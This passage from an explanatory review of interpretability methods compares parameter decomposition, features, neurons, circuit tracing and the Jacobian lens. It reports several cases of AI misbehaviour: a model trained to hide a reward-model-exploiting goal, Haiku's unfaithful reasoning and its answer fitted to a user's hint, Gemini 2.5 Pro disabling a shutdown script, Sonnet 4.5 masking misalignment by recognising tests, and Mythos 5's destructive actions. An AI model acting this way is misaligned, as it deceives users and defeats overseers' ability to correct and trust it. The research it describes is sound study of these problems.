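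These results are preliminary. Like transcoders, the bridges may match a model's activations without matching its mechanism. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suggests that a small circuit can be misleading even within a sparse model.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition leaves the model as it is and tries to divide its weights into simple pieces, each responsible for one mechanism. For a weight matrix $W$, it looks for components that satisfy

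$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_n$$

Many sets of matrices add up to $W$, so training also favours components that are simple and sets in which only a few are needed for any one input. In an invented example, a layer has the weights on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

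If the input is $(1, 1)$, the layer's output is $(3, 3)$. The component with 1.5 in every place also gives $(3, 3)$, while the other gives $(0, 0)$, so researchers can remove the other component without changing the result. For the input $(1, -1)$, the component with 1.5 in every place gives $(0, 0)$, and they can remove that one instead. The layer therefore has two separate mechanisms, but looking at individual weights would not reveal them because all four weights take part in both.

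Unlike a transcoder's features, these components are pieces of the original calculation. They could still be misleading if training produced a division that works on the available text but doesn't match how the model generalises. In the example, someone who had seen only the input $(1, 1)$ would have no evidence that the other mechanism existed.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that stored features in superposition, but it needed a lot of computing and was sensitive to its settings. Later that year, a second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, reduced both problems and worked on slightly larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* adds some evidence from real language models, splitting the weights of an attention head from the indirect-object circuit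 into components that made sense.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) stated that the field had not yet found an interpretable way to divide the weights of ordinary models. If researchers find one, the paper's methods for explaining single weights could apply to the resulting components.

### How the options compare

| | Readability | Fidelity | Training cost | Use on existing large models |
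|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features | Many have clear labels, but some are too narrow or vague | Leave error nodes and can learn the wrong mechanism | A second network for each model | Yes, including Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Neurons | Disputed, and circuits need grouping | The model's own units, with no reconstruction error | None | Yes, on open models |
| Mostly zero weights | Very good on simple tasks | Exact for the sparse model, uncertain for any other | A new and less capable model | Only through bridges |
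| Weight components | Good in toy networks | Built to add up to the original weights | A new decomposition for each model | Little evidence so far |

These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the options. For example, the 16-fold reduction from sparse weights and the 100-fold reduction from a better definition of neurons have different starting points.

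The comparison between learned features and neurons is the best measured, and the results are mixed. Transcoders outperform neurons when researchers select the neurons by activation, but neurons selected by contribution match sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons are part of the model, so they have an inherent advantage in fidelity, and the Gemma 3 measurements in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* support this.

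Much less is known about which parts are easier for people to interpret. The evidence that most neurons in large models have one main function comes from a preliminary audit whose standard is disputed. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs may make neurons cleaner, because gated layers can hold more concepts without activating more neurons, and because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their MLP neurons for each token. They haven't tested this explanation. It is also conjecture that circuits in sparse models resemble those in ordinary models, and that weight components will remain interpretable in a model with billions of parameters.

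Today, the practical choice for tracing a circuit in an existing model is between features and neurons. Neurons are a sensible starting point when nobody has trained transcoders for the model, or when the transcoders leave large errors. Features are better when a graph of neurons is too large to read, or when a researcher wants to search for one concept across many texts. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new method for learning features with MLP neurons. For circuit tracing, the most informative comparison would use the same prompts and attribution method for both, and have people label the parts without knowing whether they were features or neurons.

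## Whether circuits explain a model's reasoning and decisions

Researchers can study why a language model made a decision by listing the features that were active, reading the model's explanation of its reasoning, or tracing a circuit. The argument for tracing a circuit is that a list of active features doesn't show which ones influenced the decision, as with the Kobe Bryant prompt, and the model's explanation may be wrong.

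A circuit explains a decision well only under certain conditions:

1. People can read its parts, so the labels describe what the features do on the prompt.
2. Its arrows represent causes in the original model as well as in the replacement.
3. The simplified diagram keeps what matters, so nothing that researchers pruned would change the explanation.
4. It applies to more than one prompt. Otherwise it says little about what the model will do next.

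Current circuits meet none of these conditions fully. Labels are often rough, and tests support the direction of the arrows better than their exact strength. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. But an incomplete circuit can still explain a decision better than the alternatives do.

### What a model writes about its reasoning

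When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its circuit instead combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. Haiku described the method taught at school, which it could have learned from text without using it.

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, is more promising because the model reads it while producing the rest of its output. But it can still leave out important influences. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them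 in their reasoning.

Researchers don't always allow for this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers it surveyed explicitly treat chains of thought as a way to interpret a model. It recommends checking written reasoning against the model's internals, for example by activation patching.

Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of check on three maths problems.

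| Problem | What Haiku writes | What the graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation that uses the square root of 64 | Features that compute the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | A claim that it used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, then multiply by 5, with a hint that the result is 4 | A cosine of 0.8 | A path from 4 and 5 to 0.8 |

In the last problem, the user claims to have worked out the answer by hand. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, so it divides the user's answer by 5 and presents the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value, in radians, is about 0.76, so a reader could easily mistake 0.8 for an honest approximation.

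The researchers then inhibited each group of features on this path, which always weakened the later groups. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8, as expected from the graph. The researchers also changed the hint. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct answer.

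Anyone can change the hint without access to the model's internals. Someone who tried several hints would see the answer change to match each one, and would probably notice that the cosine was always a fifth of the hint. The graph's advantage is that it suggested this explanation from a single prompt.

The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because it takes the attention patterns as given. The case without a hint is also less certain, because the graph is incomplete and could have missed a calculation. Haiku might also, for instance, favour values near 1 or −1 because cosines are often close to them. Lindsey and colleagues accept that the problems were artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they would find.

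### A model with a hidden goal

Written reasoning is least useful when training has taught a model to conceal its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Marks and other researchers had deliberately trained to conceal its goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

The model first learned about these biases from fictional documents that described a study at Oxford. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to act on biases that it had only read about. For instance, after writing a poem, it often added a rhyming verse about the poem. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models, as well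 as particular habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using text that included the fictional documents but no conversations. One feature was active almost only on text about the fictional study or the biases it described. When the researchers put 100 short questions and statements into a conversation format, the feature was active on all of them. Without the format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases.

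Similarly, five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations but in at most 3% of the texts without the format. Training had apparently tied the biases to the model's role as an assistant, whatever the user asked about.

If a feature is active in every conversation, its activity doesn't indicate which answers it affects, so a list of active features would be of little help here. The researchers traced three answers to find out whether the bias features affected them, then inhibited those features.

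| Request | Response | Normally | With bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| The top law schools | Tells the user to call 911 if they see a crime | 42% | 6% |
| The top law schools | Urges the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| The best ingredient for soup, in one word | Names an ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the graph for the poem, features for conversations activate the bias features. The bias features and features for poetry together activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished, which promote the phrase "And now". The circuit therefore shows how the general strategy leads to the odd verse. A list of the active features would not show this connection, and neither would the model's own words.

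Only a weak path leads from the bias features to the chocolate answer. Most of the answer's support comes from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which promote "chocolate" in this model. Training had rewarded the model for recommending chocolate, and seems to have created a direct habit of doing so as well as strengthening the general strategy. The intervention alone would have been misleading, because it changed the answer even though it disrupted the weaker path. However, this conclusion depends on the relative strength of the arrows, which interventions confirm less well than their direction.

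Lindsey and colleagues knew the hidden goal and had the documents that described it, so they knew what to look for. Their results show that a circuit can explain how a known goal affects an answer, but not that someone without this knowledge would have found the goal. A bias feature is also much easier to recognise when a set of documents defines the bias.

### Decisions that take more than one word

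An attribution graph explains one output token, but a decision may not happen at any single token. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asks how to make one. Haiku spells out the word, starts to give instructions, and refuses only later.

When Haiku wrote "BOMB", features for bombs and for requests for instructions were both active, but they mostly failed to activate the features for harmful requests. The researchers suspected that Haiku had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something. Setting a bomb-making feature at that word to ten times the value it reached later could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most.

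By the time Haiku had written "To make a bomb," it represented the request as one for making a bomb, but it had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at that point. Its tendency to refuse the request competed with its tendency to finish the explanation it had begun. Once it named an ingredient, it was very likely to continue the list until the end of the sentence or clause, and starting a new sentence made refusal easier.

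To reach this explanation, the researchers had to compare several graphs, sample many continuations and test the model with its attention patterns free to change. The task would be far larger for a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, because every word is a possible starting point for a graph and the researcher has to decide which ones matter. Such a model may also call outside tools, whose results change what it does next.

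A graph traced back from the next word can also leave out information that the model represents but does not output. For example, if a text quotes an abusive message and then describes how a website responded, the model may continue with "removed". The graph would explain that word but not how the model detected the abuse. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead traces graphs back from the score of a probe, such as one trained to detect toxic text.

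In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-word graph always changed the next word but lowered the score only to 102. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for representing a concept and for choosing a word.

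The separation is less clear than these figures suggest, because the two graphs shared many features. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score the most and changed the next word in 38% of cases. The results for truthfulness were also weaker. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph barely changed the truthfulness score. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. The method is still useful for examining concepts that don't appear in the answer, since an ordinary graph may omit them.

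### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This is an impression rather than a measured rate, and a satisfying explanation may still be wrong. Their published examples all come from that quarter. They call these examples existence proofs, meaning they show that a mechanism operates in a particular case but not how common it is.

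The one-quarter rate is less of a problem for researchers who want to discover what kinds of mechanism exist, because they can learn a lot from a few readable graphs. It is more serious for someone who has to explain a particular harmful answer and can't choose another prompt if the graph is unreadable.

Tracing also takes a lot of skilled work. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often see the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing takes longer. If unsuccessful graphs took as long as successful ones, each useful explanation would take four to eight hours before testing. Automatic grouping of features may reduce this time, but researchers would still have to check the groups.

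For safety audits, the main question is what to conclude when a search finds nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models have a dangerous hidden goal, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only from 10% to 7.7%. (The one-quarter figure isn't a known detection rate.) Lindsey and colleagues similarly think that their methods would quite likely miss a safety problem, and that a clean result would therefore be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

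Feature splitting also makes it hard to tell how widely a circuit applies. Counting the features that two prompts share underestimates how general a mechanism is, because the model may use different narrow features for the same step on each prompt.

### Simpler tools

The effort of tracing circuits matters more because other methods may also explain a model's behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) announced that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on long chains of thought and on models that act in complex environments. They now choose a practical task, try the simplest methods first, and judge any method by how well it does on that task.

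Nanda and colleagues give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving a series of maths problems. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They ended their investigation there, without tracing anything inside the model.

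In this example, unlike the cosine problem, the written reasoning supplied a good explanation, and changing the prompt tested it. A chain of thought can therefore suggest valuable hypotheses, even though it isn't reliable evidence by itself.

The other main example is about changing behaviour rather than explaining it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses this case to argue for testing methods on practical tasks. He has also told 80,000 Hours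 that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

None of this shows that simpler tools explain decisions as well as circuits do. Researchers could use the direction in Sonnet 4.5 to suppress the model's recognition of tests without learning how it recognises them. Probes can detect a concept only after someone has chosen which one to look for. Nanda and colleagues themselves find sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things, and recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who already have suitable transcoders.

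Lindsey and colleagues defend their method on similar grounds, arguing that a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis but that forming one is often harder. The planned rhymes, for example, surprised them. They admit they didn't formally record their expectations in advance, so the claim that graphs produced surprises depends on their own judgement.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, makes a broader case for detailed understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing at each step, instead of guessing from the messages the program prints. He argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works. But he accepts that current methods are far from this goal, since every one scores zero on the strictest measures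 he and his colleagues can devise. He describes circuit tracing as giving up some rigour to handle large commercial models.

A commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because no person could hold all of a model's detail in their head. Even answering one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. This is a convincing argument against complete understanding, but circuits don't need to provide that. The hidden-goal graphs are useful if they identify the main causes of an answer, even if they leave out most of what the model was doing.

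Anthropic has also started to use attribution graphs in its safety assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the practical tools the company experimented with when assessing whether the model behaves as intended. The graphs had a supporting role, since the card presents tests and reports of the model's behaviour as its primary evidence.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This finding doesn't yet explain why the model acts as it does, because it might represent an action as wrong without that affecting what it does.

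### Words the model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed another way to study unspoken reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations of words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes through a shared workspace.

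Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer, at the same position and at later ones.
2. Average this over positions and 1,000 varied prompts to get one matrix, $J_\ell$, for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation $h_\ell$ by the matrix, then use the model's own output step to turn the result into scores for words.

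In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. The averaging matters because an activation can affect the output of one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. The lens keeps only the effect that the activation tends to have in general.

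When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, it showed the model identifying a bug in code or a malicious instruction in search results.

Each word has a direction in the residual stream, and "J-space" is the researchers' term for the activations that a few of these directions can describe. The J-space accounts for only a small part of the model's activity but seems to matter for reasoning. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This resembles the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas experiment. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and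 recalled simple facts, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The lens could be more practical than circuit tracing for some audits, because it doesn't require a transcoder and auditors can apply it to every position in a text. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another model trained to write malicious code. As in the earlier hidden-goal experiment, the researchers knew what these models had learned.

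A training experiment provides further evidence that these representations affect decisions. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, which the researchers hadn't directly trained. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. The words a model could say may therefore be a better guide to its decisions than the text it writes.

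The researchers call the lens imperfect. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. The researchers don't claim that a language model has the full structure that the theory describes in the brain, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experience. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their questions influenced the Anthropic paper before it was finished, so the commentary is not an entirely independent review.

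The lens has the same weakness as a list of active features when used to explain a decision. It can show that "bias" is present, but not what caused it to appear or which answer it affected. It also can't describe the automatic processing outside the J-space, which according to the paper is most of what a model does. Researchers might be able to combine the lens with attribution graphs, because Palit and colleagues have shown that a graph can start from a direction in the residual stream instead of an output word. A graph starting from the "bias" direction could show which parts of a conversation activated it.
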